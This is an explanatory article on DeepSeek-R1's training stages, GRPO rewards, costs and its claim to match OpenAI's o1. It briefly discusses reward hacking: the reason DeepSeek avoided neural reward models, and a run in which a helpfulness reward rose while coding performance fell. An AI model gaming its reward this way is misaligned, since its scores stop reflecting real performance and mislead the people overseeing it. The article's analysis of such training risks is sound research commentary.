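# DeepSeek-R1: its training stages, benchmark claims and distilled models

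## What DeepSeek-R1 is and how reinforcement learning trains a model to reason

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) advertised "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1", the leading reasoning model of the time. In the accompanying technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI limited that claim to reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming. It also claimed that a language model can acquire strong reasoning through trial and error alone, without anyone showing it worked examples, and this claim has held up better than the first.

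A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. If it is given a question, it may answer or write more questions, since both are plausible continuations. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

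Developers have two main ways to make a base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RL therefore needs a way to score answers but no examples. DeepSeek argued that SFT's reliance on examples hinders reasoning, because human solutions often leave out the checking and backtracking that led to them.

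The reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer is its chain of thought. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1, which was trained with RL on its chain of thought, solved 74% of the problems on a hard high-school mathematics exam with one attempt at each. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's accuracy kept rising with more RL and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI described the training only in general terms, so other laboratories had no published method for reproducing the result. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons. In December, OpenAI released an updated version, o1-2024-12-17, which scored 79.2% on the same exam and is listed as "o1-1217" in DeepSeek's comparison.

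### The report and its versions

DeepSeek has published three versions of its account of R1: a preprint in January 2025, an article in *Nature* with a long supplement in September 2025, and a revised preprint in January 2026 that includes much of the added material. The differences matter when weighing the evidence, because the first preprint left out a good deal of it.

The January 2025 text describes R1's training stages and gives the main benchmark results and the size of the largest SFT dataset (about 800,000 samples). It omits scores for the checkpoints between stages, the number of questions used for RL, the number of answers the model sampled per question in training, the training cost and any safety evaluation. DeepSeek supplied all of these later, many of them in the supplement to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). According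 to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team responded to referees' comments by toning down its anthropomorphic descriptions and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. DeepSeek still did not publish the training data.

DeepSeek's cost figure drew the most attention. The company put the total at $294,000, for 147,000 GPU hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That sum covers R1, the RL-only sister model R1-Zero, and the creation of SFT data. It excludes the base model, on which the company had spent roughly $6 million according to Scientific American, and DeepSeek's table doesn't list the preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

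### The tests

Most of the scores in all three versions are pass@1, the average share of questions that a model answers correctly in a single attempt. One attempt per question would make for a noisy measurement, so DeepSeek sampled many answers to each question and averaged: 64 on some tests, as few as 8 on others. Five tests recur throughout:

- AIME 2024, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students.
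- MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, on the whole easier than AIME.
- Codeforces, a programming contest site, where the result is a rating on the scale used for human competitors.
- GPQA Diamond, multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at the level of a doctorate.
- LiveCodeBench, programming problems collected over a stated period, here August 2024 to January 2025.

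### From scores to training: GRPO

The RL algorithm behind R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It grades each answer against other answers to the same question. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, 16 in R1's case.
2. A scoring rule gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
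3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. The outcome is the answer's advantage.
4. Training changes the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become likelier and answers with a negative advantage become less likely, within limits.

In symbols, the advantage of answer *i* with reward r_i is

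A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25. With rewards of 1 and 0 the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The four strong pushes up and the twelve weak pushes down add up to zero. The same arithmetic gives these values for other groups:

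| Correct answers out of 16 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | no signal | no signal |

When only one answer in a group is correct, it gets a large advantage, but it is just one of the answers that contribute to the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that with rewards of 1 and 0, the group's update equals the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favors the correct answers and the average direction that favors the wrong ones. The standard deviation is largest when half the answers are correct, so an evenly split group changes the model most, other things being equal.

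A unanimous group, in which the answers are all right or all wrong, does not change the model. If all 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 1 and every reward minus the mean is 0. If all 16 are wrong, the mean is 0 and the differences are again 0. (The standard deviation is 0 too, so the formula strictly gives 0/0, which GRPO treats as an advantage of zero.) Unanimous groups are common on hard questions. A question that the model solves one time in a hundred will produce 16 failures about 85% of the time. On Big-Math, a dataset of about 215,000 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of wasted groups at 44% when each group has eight answers. The RL system in *DAPO* (2025) avoids this waste by sampling extra questions and discarding those with unanimous groups.

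GRPO can only strengthen what the model already manages some of the time. The base model therefore has to get some of the questions right before training starts, and good training questions are ones it solves on some attempts but not others.

Step 4 limits changes to the model in two ways. The first, clipping, uses the ratio of an answer's probability under the changed model to its probability under the model that wrote it. Once that ratio moves past a set margin in the favored direction, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. A fixed reference would hold the model back over thousands of training steps, so DeepSeek periodically replaced it with the latest model. In a smaller run whose settings are given in the supplement, it did this every 400 steps.

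GRPO's main advantage over the older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), is that it doesn't need a second network to predict rewards. PPO normally trains this network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. That takes memory and computation, and the prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later discard what it wrote earlier. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek compared the two methods on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. This supports using GRPO because it needs less memory, computation and tuning, but it is little evidence that R1's results depended on GRPO.

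### Rules in place of a reward model

GRPO depends on the scores given to the model's outputs. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used two rule-based rewards, meaning scores that a fixed check computes. The accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer is right. In mathematics, the model must put its answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. In programming, the code must pass test cases. The format reward depends on whether the model has put its reasoning between the designated tags. Neither reward measures the quality of the reasoning.

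The usual alternative is a reward model, a neural network trained to score answers. DeepSeek avoided it for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring without doing the task any better. A longer RL run gives the model more chances to find such flaws, and retraining the reward model to fix them would have required more computation and complicated the training process. DeepSeek gave no evidence of reward hacking in January. The supplement gives one example, a run with a reward model for helpfulness in which the reward rose while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

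Rule-based rewards work only where a program can recognize a right answer, which is why DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its RL data. An essay can't be scored this way either, because it has no reference answer. And since only the final answer counts, a chain of thought that reaches the right number through bad reasoning earns the same reward as a sound one.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT beforehand, to produce R1-Zero. It used a short template to instruct the model to reason before answering, but deliberately left out any instruction to reflect or use a particular strategy, to see what would develop without one.

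R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. In the January 2025 preprint, DeepSeek reported a final figure of 71.0%. R1-Zero's GPQA Diamond score also rose between the preprint and the later version, from 73.3% to 75.8%, while its results on the other three tests stayed the same. A different checkpoint would probably have changed all five results, so it seems more likely that DeepSeek changed how it ran those two tests. The difference between the two AIME figures is small compared with the gain from training. Accuracy improved most on the hardest problems. On the top difficulty level of the MATH dataset, it rose from about 55% to 90%, while on the easier levels it reached 90% or more early and stayed there.

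The answers also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the training did not reward length. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's output and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. In January the company highlighted an "aha moment", a passage in which an intermediate version of the model stops and starts re-evaluating its solution, and described such behavior as arising spontaneously through RL.

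Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any RL, on 500 mathematics problems and found a fair amount of self-reflection, including "Aha" and "wait". This is less surprising given that DeepSeek has acknowledged that the base model's training text held a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. RL made self-reflection much more common in R1-Zero but did not introduce it. Liu and colleagues also found that self-reflection in R1-Zero's own answers did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

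They also offered a more mundane explanation for part of the growth in length. GRPO usually divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it. A long wrong answer therefore takes a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. When they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation in experiments on smaller models, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy held up. It is uncertain how far this applies to R1-Zero, since the formula DeepSeek printed for R1 shows no division by length, but longer answers are not by themselves a sign of better reasoning.

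R1-Zero scored well, but its reasoning was hard to read and it often mixed languages within one answer. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to a base model trained mostly on Chinese and English. Training did not correct these problems because a muddled, bilingual chain of thought that ended in the right answer earned the same reward as a clear one. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and built R1 in four stages that alternate SFT with RL, starting with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.

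## The four training stages and what was measured after each

DeepSeek kept a copy of the model after each of the first three stages, under the names Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, and the fourth stage produced R1. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for all of them, next to R1-Zero's:

| | R1-Zero | Dev1 (cold start) | Dev2 (reasoning RL) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (final RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
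| GPQA Diamond, % | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| ArenaHard, % | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

ArenaHard is a set of open-ended requests. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compares each answer with another model's, and the score is the win rate. R1-Zero is in the table for comparison but is not a stage of R1. R1's first training examples drew on its outputs, but Dev1 started from the same base model as R1-Zero.

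### Stage 1: cold start

DeepSeek first fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a small set of readable reasoning examples, the cold-start data. It put their number only at "thousands", so treat the more exact counts in some secondary sources with caution. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains how the team made them:

1. R1-Zero wrote several answers to each of several thousand varied questions.
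2. Filters kept the answers that had a correct result and a readable format, and dropped those that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using their versions as examples.
4. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, tidied the reasoning and put it into the language of the question. It also wrote out a short solution, because R1-Zero had given only the bare result.
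5. Annotators checked what the language models had written.

The team collected 5,151 programming problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two coding competition sites. Neither site publishes its test cases, so the team used an older DeepSeek model to write programs that generated new ones. They used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then selected tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

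In January, DeepSeek gave technical reasons for the cold start: it would avoid an unstable early phase of RL, and it improved performance. In the supplement, the company called the motive "primarily product-driven", because users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person's thoughts. R1 therefore tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun. DeepSeek conceded that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and attributed the style mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than human-like intelligence. Because the musing tone of R1's chains of thought is partly deliberate, it is poor evidence of what RL produces by itself.

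Dev1 followed instructions much better than R1-Zero, scoring 71.7% against 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of obeying format instructions. It scored 19 points lower on AIME, which DeepSeek described as a partial degradation caused by the small dataset. "Degradation" is a little misleading, because Dev1 had not yet had any RL. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME before R1-Zero's training, so training on a few thousand examples produced about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero got from its whole RL run. So few examples were enough only because R1-Zero's RL run had already developed this kind of reasoning.

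### Stage 2: reasoning RL with a language reward

Dev1 then went through the same kind of RL as R1-Zero, with GRPO and rule-based rewards. DeepSeek's table of RL data lists about 80,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science, 17,000 in programming and 15,000 in logic. To stop the model from mixing languages, the team added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

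Suppose the question is in English and the chain of thought has 400 words, 40 of them Chinese. The language reward is 360/400 = 0.9, which DeepSeek adds to the other rewards. Leaving the format reward aside, a correct answer with that chain of thought scores 1.9, a correct answer entirely in English scores 2.0, and a wrong answer entirely in English scores 1.0. A correct answer never scores below a wrong one, no matter how much its chain of thought mixes languages.

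The language reward has a stronger effect than it appears from these numbers, because GRPO divides each answer's difference from the group's average reward by the spread of rewards in the group. For example, a group might contain 16 correct answers, 15 entirely in English and one that mixes languages and gets a language reward of 0.9. Without the language reward, the model would learn nothing from this group. With it, the mixed answer gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer would get among 15 right ones. On questions the model has mastered, a few stray words can therefore be penalized as heavily as a wrong answer.

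DeepSeek also set GRPO's clipping margin very wide, at 10. An answer's probability could rise elevenfold before clipping took effect, and clipping did not limit how far a bad answer's probability could fall. According to the revised report, a narrower margin hurt performance by cutting off the training signal for many tokens, while a wider one risked instability.

Dev2 gained 15 points on AIME and almost 5 on GPQA. On LiveCodeBench, it improved from 73.3% to 81.8% on medium problems and from 23.2% to 30.4% on hard ones. Accuracy on easy problems was already 99.5%. Its ArenaHard score fell by almost 4 points, which is unsurprising because this stage rewarded only checkable answers and consistent language.

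#### What the language reward costs

DeepSeek tested the language reward by running RL on its distilled 7-billion-parameter model, once with the reward and once without. Language consistency declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy on AIME was about the same in both runs, and the LiveCodeBench score was slightly lower with the reward. The loss in performance therefore looks small, but the evidence is one comparison on two benchmarks, using a model about a hundredth the size of R1.

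Outside studies have found much larger losses in accuracy in other settings. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, blocked English words while QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese reasoning model, answered questions in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH-500 but rose on questions from China's university entrance exam. Because the researchers restricted a finished model, which had no chance to adapt, their results are weak evidence about the effects of training with a reward.

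In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran RL on three small models, including a distilled R1 model, and tested them on mathematics in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. When only correct answers earned a reward, the models almost never reasoned in the language of the question. Adding a small bonus for doing so lowered average accuracy from 41.9% to 32.0%, from 48.1% to 36.7% and from 63.0% to 55.6%. DeepSeek's RL questions were all in Chinese or English, which its model reasons well in, and this probably explains why its own ablation shows so little harm.

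It is also unclear how much the reward reduced language mixing in R1 itself. On Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems, Li and colleagues found language switches in 27.1% of R1's answers but only 10.9% of R1-Zero's. This conflicts with DeepSeek's account, and they suggest the reason is that they always took the model's most likely next token instead of sampling. Overall, R1 used fewer tokens from the other language than R1-Zero, 0.38% against 0.82%. Because the reward counts words and not switches, an occasional English term barely lowers it.

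#### Did the cold start improve performance?

In the January *DeepSeek-R1* paper, DeepSeek wrote that with carefully designed cold-start data, "we observe better performance against DeepSeek-R1-Zero." Dev2 offers the fairest test available of that claim, since both models had been through reasoning RL. Dev2 was clearly better at programming, scoring 63.5% on LiveCodeBench against R1-Zero's 50.0% and rating 243 points higher on Codeforces. In mathematics, it tied on MATH-500 but scored lower on AIME and on China's national high-school olympiad (73.9% against 88.1%). It also scored lower on the science questions of GPQA.

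The claim had stronger support in January, when R1-Zero's reported AIME score was 71.0%, almost 9 points below the finished R1. R1-Zero's later, higher score reduces that gap to 2 points. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%, more than 4 points below R1-Zero's later score, and it also trailed R1-Zero in the January figures.

R1-Zero's advantage in mathematics and science may come from longer answers, longer training or the absence of a language reward, so it doesn't show that cold-start data harms performance in those subjects. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and from step 8,200 it could write answers of up to 65,536 tokens. DeepSeek reported a significant jump in its performance at that point. The limit stayed at 32,768 tokens during R1's reasoning RL.

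### Stage 3: rejection sampling and a fresh start

Once reasoning RL had converged, DeepSeek used Dev2 to produce training data. Dev2 generated several answers to each question, and the team kept only the correct ones (rejection sampling). Fixed rules could not check every answer in this larger collection, so DeepSeek-V3 checked some by comparing them with reference answers. The team also removed chains of thought that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples.

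About 200,000 more examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek took some of these from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. For some tasks it had V3 write a chain of thought before the answer, but not for simple messages such as "hello".

The supplement breaks the set down:

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
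| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

General examples make up 22% of the set but only about 6% of its text, because they are short. Mathematics and code make up 92% of the text. Almost all the examples are a single question and answer, which DeepSeek acknowledged may limit R1 in longer conversations.

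DeepSeek then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the whole set instead of continuing from Dev2, so Dev2's only contribution to R1 was the text of its correct answers. The company used the same 800,000 examples to train its smaller distilled models.

Dev3 did about as well as Dev2 on math and competitive programming. It scored 78.1% on AIME against Dev2's 74.0%, a difference of little more than one of the exam's 30 problems. It was slightly better on Codeforces and slightly worse on MATH-500. Its largest gain was on Aider-Polyglot, a test of practical code editing, where its score rose from 25.6% to 44.8%. DeepSeek credits the software-engineering examples in the new data. Dev3 got worse on some knowledge tests, including C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, where it fell from 91.9% to 86.4%.

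### Stage 4: final RL with preference rewards

The last stage combined reasoning questions, still with rule-based rewards, and general requests, for which DeepSeek trained two reward models.

The team trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order so that their position would not bias the average. The team kept only pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers so that the model would not learn to prefer long ones. It trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

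The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, so that it interferes less with the reasoning. The safety model scores the whole response, including the chain of thought, where harmful content could otherwise go unnoticed.

This stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek found that more steps with the helpfulness model could lead to reward hacking, citing the run mentioned earlier, in which the reward rose while performance on Codeforces fell. The supplement's graph of that run covers about 700 steps, and its scale for the share of problems solved runs from 28% to 36%. The graph shows that a rising reward doesn't guarantee a better model. It is weaker evidence of hacking in the strict sense, because Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness, and the model may have become more helpful while losing some of its programming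 skill. An independent rating of the answers would have shown whether they became more helpful.

The finished R1 gained most on tests of general quality. Its ArenaHard score rose from 75.6% to 92.3%, and its AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 62.1% to 87.6%. Both tests use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. These gains are weaker evidence of general quality than they appear, because DeepSeek had V3 judge the helpfulness pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the training target closely resembled the test. R1 clearly learned to write answers that language models prefer, but it is less certain from these two scores how much human readers would notice.

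DeepSeek called the improvements in code and mathematics marginal. That fits AIME and LiveCodeBench, where R1 gained less than 2 points, but not Codeforces, where its rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage. DeepSeek estimated the ratings from only ten contests, so part of the rise may be noise. Safety training lowered R1's score on a Chinese test of factual knowledge from 66.9% to 63.7%. DeepSeek said in January that the score would have been above 70% if R1 had not learned to refuse some of the questions.

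### Why the table is not a clean ablation

Each stage changes several things at once, so comparing their scores is not a clean ablation. Dev2 differs from R1-Zero in its starting point, rewards, length limit and amount of training, and it may also differ in its questions. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions, or 1.6 passes through its data. That implies about 208,000 questions, far more than the 80,000 reasoning questions in DeepSeek's table. Dev3 combines a restart from the base model with a new and much larger dataset. In the final stage, R1 had 1,300 steps of reasoning RL before DeepSeek added the preference rewards. DeepSeek published no scores from that point, so nobody can tell which part of the stage raised the Codeforces rating.

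The table supports a narrower conclusion, that the full sequence produced a model far more usable than R1-Zero and about as good at competition mathematics. DeepSeek didn't test whether all four stages were needed for this result.

### What the training cost

Most of the computing went into R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it on 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same number of GPUs for about 80 hours.

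| | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $82,000 figure understates the cost of R1 because it excludes the training of R1-Zero, which supplied the cold-start data. The table omits the costs of the base model and the annotators.

### How DeepSeek later changed the recipe

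DeepSeek soon dropped the four-stage process. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, programming or web search. Each specialist goes through its own large RL run and then generates training examples for the final model, much as Dev2 did for Dev3. After learning from these examples, the final model goes through a single RL stage that combines reasoning, tool use and human preferences. DeepSeek says it merged the stages because models trained in successive stages tend to forget what they learned earlier.

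DeepSeek kept the language-consistency reward and added a penalty for length. It also kept GRPO, but the advantage formula no longer divides by the standard deviation, which removes the magnifying effect described above. For general requests, a reward model that writes out its judgment applies a separate set of criteria to each prompt. DeepSeek also spent far more on this part of training, over 10% of the cost of pre-training, compared with about 5% for R1 and R1-Zero together.

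*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the mixed RL stage as well. More than ten specialist models, each trained with SFT and then GRPO, teach the final model through on-policy distillation. The final model generates its own answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward those of the relevant specialist. Stage 3 of R1's training instead trained the model on finished answers that another model had generated. DeepSeek says the new method largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed RL.

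V4's training also does not use reward models that output only a number, like the ones in R1's final stage. Where no rule can check an answer, the model being trained grades the answers itself against written criteria, and RL improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores "highly robust".

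## The claim to match OpenAI's o1, and how well it is supported

DeepSeek wrote in the abstract of the January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, that R1 "achieves performance comparable to OpenAI-o1-1217 on reasoning tasks." The abstract of the *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, doesn't mention o1, and DeepSeek moved the comparison to the supplement.

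DeepSeek tested R1 on 20 benchmarks and had o1 scores for ten of them:

| | R1 | o1-1217 | R1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 79.8 | 79.2 | +0.6 |
| MATH-500, % | 97.3 | 96.4 | +0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, % | 65.9 | 63.4 | +2.5 |
| Codeforces rating (percentile) | 2029 (96.3) | 2061 (96.6) | −32 (−0.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), % | 49.2 | 48.9 | +0.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing), % | 53.3 | 61.7 | −8.4 |
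| GPQA Diamond, % | 71.5 | 75.7 | −4.2 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge), % | 90.8 | 91.8 | −1.0 |
| DROP (questions about a passage), F1 score | 92.2 | 90.2 | +2.0 |
| SimpleQA (short questions on obscure facts), % | 30.1 | 47.0 | −16.9 |

R1 and o1 each lead on five tests, but o1's leads are larger. In mathematics and contest programming, their scores are close and well above those of most other models of the time. On AIME, the next best model in DeepSeek's comparison was OpenAI's smaller o1-mini, with 63.6%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2% and GPT-4o 9.3%.

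Whether R1 matched o1 on "reasoning tasks" depends partly on whether GPQA counts as a reasoning benchmark. In the preprint's summary of results, DeepSeek put GPQA under "Knowledge" and said R1 was slightly below o1 there. Elsewhere in the preprint, it included GPQA in a table of "reasoning-related benchmarks" that compared R1-Zero with o1. GPQA's science questions require both knowledge and reasoning, so a fair version of the claim would have mentioned that R1 trailed o1 on them.

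SimpleQA tests factual recall, so o1's large lead there doesn't count against the claim. The lead may also be smaller than DeepSeek reported, because OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* gives o1-1217 a score of 42.6%, compared with 47.0% in DeepSeek's paper.

### How DeepSeek measured R1, and where o1's scores came from

DeepSeek sampled 64 answers from R1 for each AIME and GPQA question, 16 for MATH-500 and Codeforces, and 8 for LiveCodeBench. It used a temperature of 0.6, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token, and capped each output at 32,768 tokens. DeepSeek found that the usual alternative, always taking the most likely token, made long reasoning repetitive and scores unstable across checkpoints. It also removed worked examples from several prompts because they tend to make R1 perform worse.

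DeepSeek copied o1's scores from official reports instead of running the model itself, explaining that OpenAI's API was hard to reach from mainland China. VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens its most powerful model o1 up to third party developers* quotes OpenAI's results as 79.2 on AIME and 48.9 on SWE-bench Verified, the same as in DeepSeek's table. But correctly copied scores can still come from a different kind of test. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a reasoning score should be attributed to the whole setup, including the prompt, sampling settings, token limit and rule for choosing an answer. By that standard, the comparison is incomplete because DeepSeek did not fully describe the setup behind o1's scores, as it did for its own.

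The Codeforces ratings are the hardest to compare. DeepSeek estimated R1's rating from ten Division 2 contests, which are aimed at competitors below the top ranks, and had experts write the test cases. OpenAI had placed the September 2024 version of o1 in the 89th percentile. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, that meant a rating of 1673, with ten submissions allowed per problem. Yet DeepSeek's preprint lists the September version at 1843. A disagreement of 170 points about one model is more than five times the 32 points that separate R1 from o1-1217. Even if both ratings were exact, 32 points would mean little. Under the standard Elo formula, o1 would beat R1 in about 55% of contests:

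1 / (1 + 10^(−32/400)) ≈ 0.55

The LiveCodeBench figure for o1 is also doubtful. DeepSeek gives 63.4% for o1-1217, and the preprint gives the same score for the September version, although the two models differ by about 5 points on AIME. The models may have tied, or DeepSeek may have used one model's score for both.

DeepSeek evidently gained access to o1 later, since the supplement includes o1-1217's results on DeepSeek's own safety questions, which the company could not have copied from an OpenAI report. It could presumably have run o1 on at least the small reasoning tests too, but the published comparison still uses the copied scores.

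### What a gap of 0.6 points means

AIME 2024 consists of two papers with 15 problems each, so one problem is worth 100/30 = 3.33 percentage points. The gap between the models is therefore

(79.8 − 79.2) / 3.33 = 0.18 of a problem

On average, R1 solved 23.94 of the 30 problems and o1 solved 23.76.

Chance alone could produce a difference of this size. R1's score averages 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, or 1,920 attempts. With a success rate of about 0.8, the standard error from sampling is at most

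√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,920) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points

That is more than the gap between the two scores, even without counting any uncertainty in o1's. The preprint's statement that R1 "slightly" surpassed o1 on AIME matches the printed scores, but those scores only support calling the models "comparable".

The other small gaps warrant similar caution. R1's lead on MATH-500 is 4.5 problems out of 500, and its deficit on GPQA Diamond is about eight questions out of 198. The GPQA deficit is stronger evidence of a difference than the AIME gap, but still weak.

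### Newer exams and outside comparisons

DeepSeek also reported results on two newer American exams. Students take the AMC 12 to qualify for AIME. Invitations to the national olympiad are based on an index, the AMC score plus ten times the AIME score, and the cutoff was 251.5.

| | AMC 12 2024 (of 150) | AIME 2025 (of 15) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 143.7 | 11.3 | 256.7 |
| o1-1217 | 141.0 | 12.0 | 261.0 |
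| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.3 | 3.3 | 131.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 2.0 | 104.0 |
| Human participants, average | 61.7 | 6.2 | 123.7 |

R1 beats o1 on the AMC by less than half a question, since a correct answer earns 6 points, and o1 beats R1 on the AIME by 0.7 of a problem. Both models would have qualified for the olympiad. These results support DeepSeek's claim better than AIME 2024 does, because students took the 2025 AIME in February, after R1's release. But they come from very few questions, and DeepSeek doesn't explain how it got o1's scores. The 2025 AIME score can't have come from OpenAI's December 2024 announcement, which predates the exam, so somebody must have run o1 on it, with unknown settings.

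Chatbot Arena provided an early comparison that DeepSeek didn't control. On this public site, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. On 24 January 2025, four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 in the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. Users judged R1 and o1 under the same procedure, which was not the case for the results in DeepSeek's own table. But the ranking was based on a few days of votes, and it measures which answers people prefer across all sorts of questions. It is consistent with DeepSeek's claim that the models were close in overall quality, but it can't confirm a tie in mathematics.

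Outside evidence also makes o1's official mathematics scores more credible. Epoch AI's *o1* page lists the model at 95% on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, in line with the 96.4% on MATH-500 that DeepSeek used. Scientific American reported that Huan Sun of Ohio State University and colleagues tested R1 on scientific tasks such as analyzing and plotting data. They found that R1 was not the most accurate model but had one of the best balances of ability and cost. This shows that R1 was useful beyond competition problems, though not that it equaled o1.

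### Had R1 already seen the questions?

A model can score well on a published exam because its training text included the questions and answers. DeepSeek tried to prevent this with a 10-gram filter, which discards any text that shares a run of ten consecutive words or tokens with a test question or its reference solution. In mathematics alone, the filter removed about six million texts from the potential pre-training data. For later training, DeepSeek took mathematics questions only from competitions held before 2023 and applied the same filter.

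DeepSeek acknowledged that the filter misses reworded questions. Suppose a test question is to find the number of ways to seat five people around a table so that two of them are not neighbors. A web page might contain the same problem, worded as how many arrangements of five diners keep Ana and Ben apart. The two versions share no run of ten words. The filter would also miss a Chinese translation of an English question.

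DeepSeek's warning covers only benchmarks released before 2024, which is too narrow. The base model's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, and AIME 2024 took place in January and February of that year, so discussions of its problems had months to spread online before the cutoff. MATH and GPQA are older. The cutoff does protect two tests, China's 2024 high-school olympiad and LiveCodeBench, whose problems date from August 2024 onward. But LiveCodeBench is only partly protected, because DeepSeek gave a date limit for the mathematics questions in its later training but not for the programming questions.

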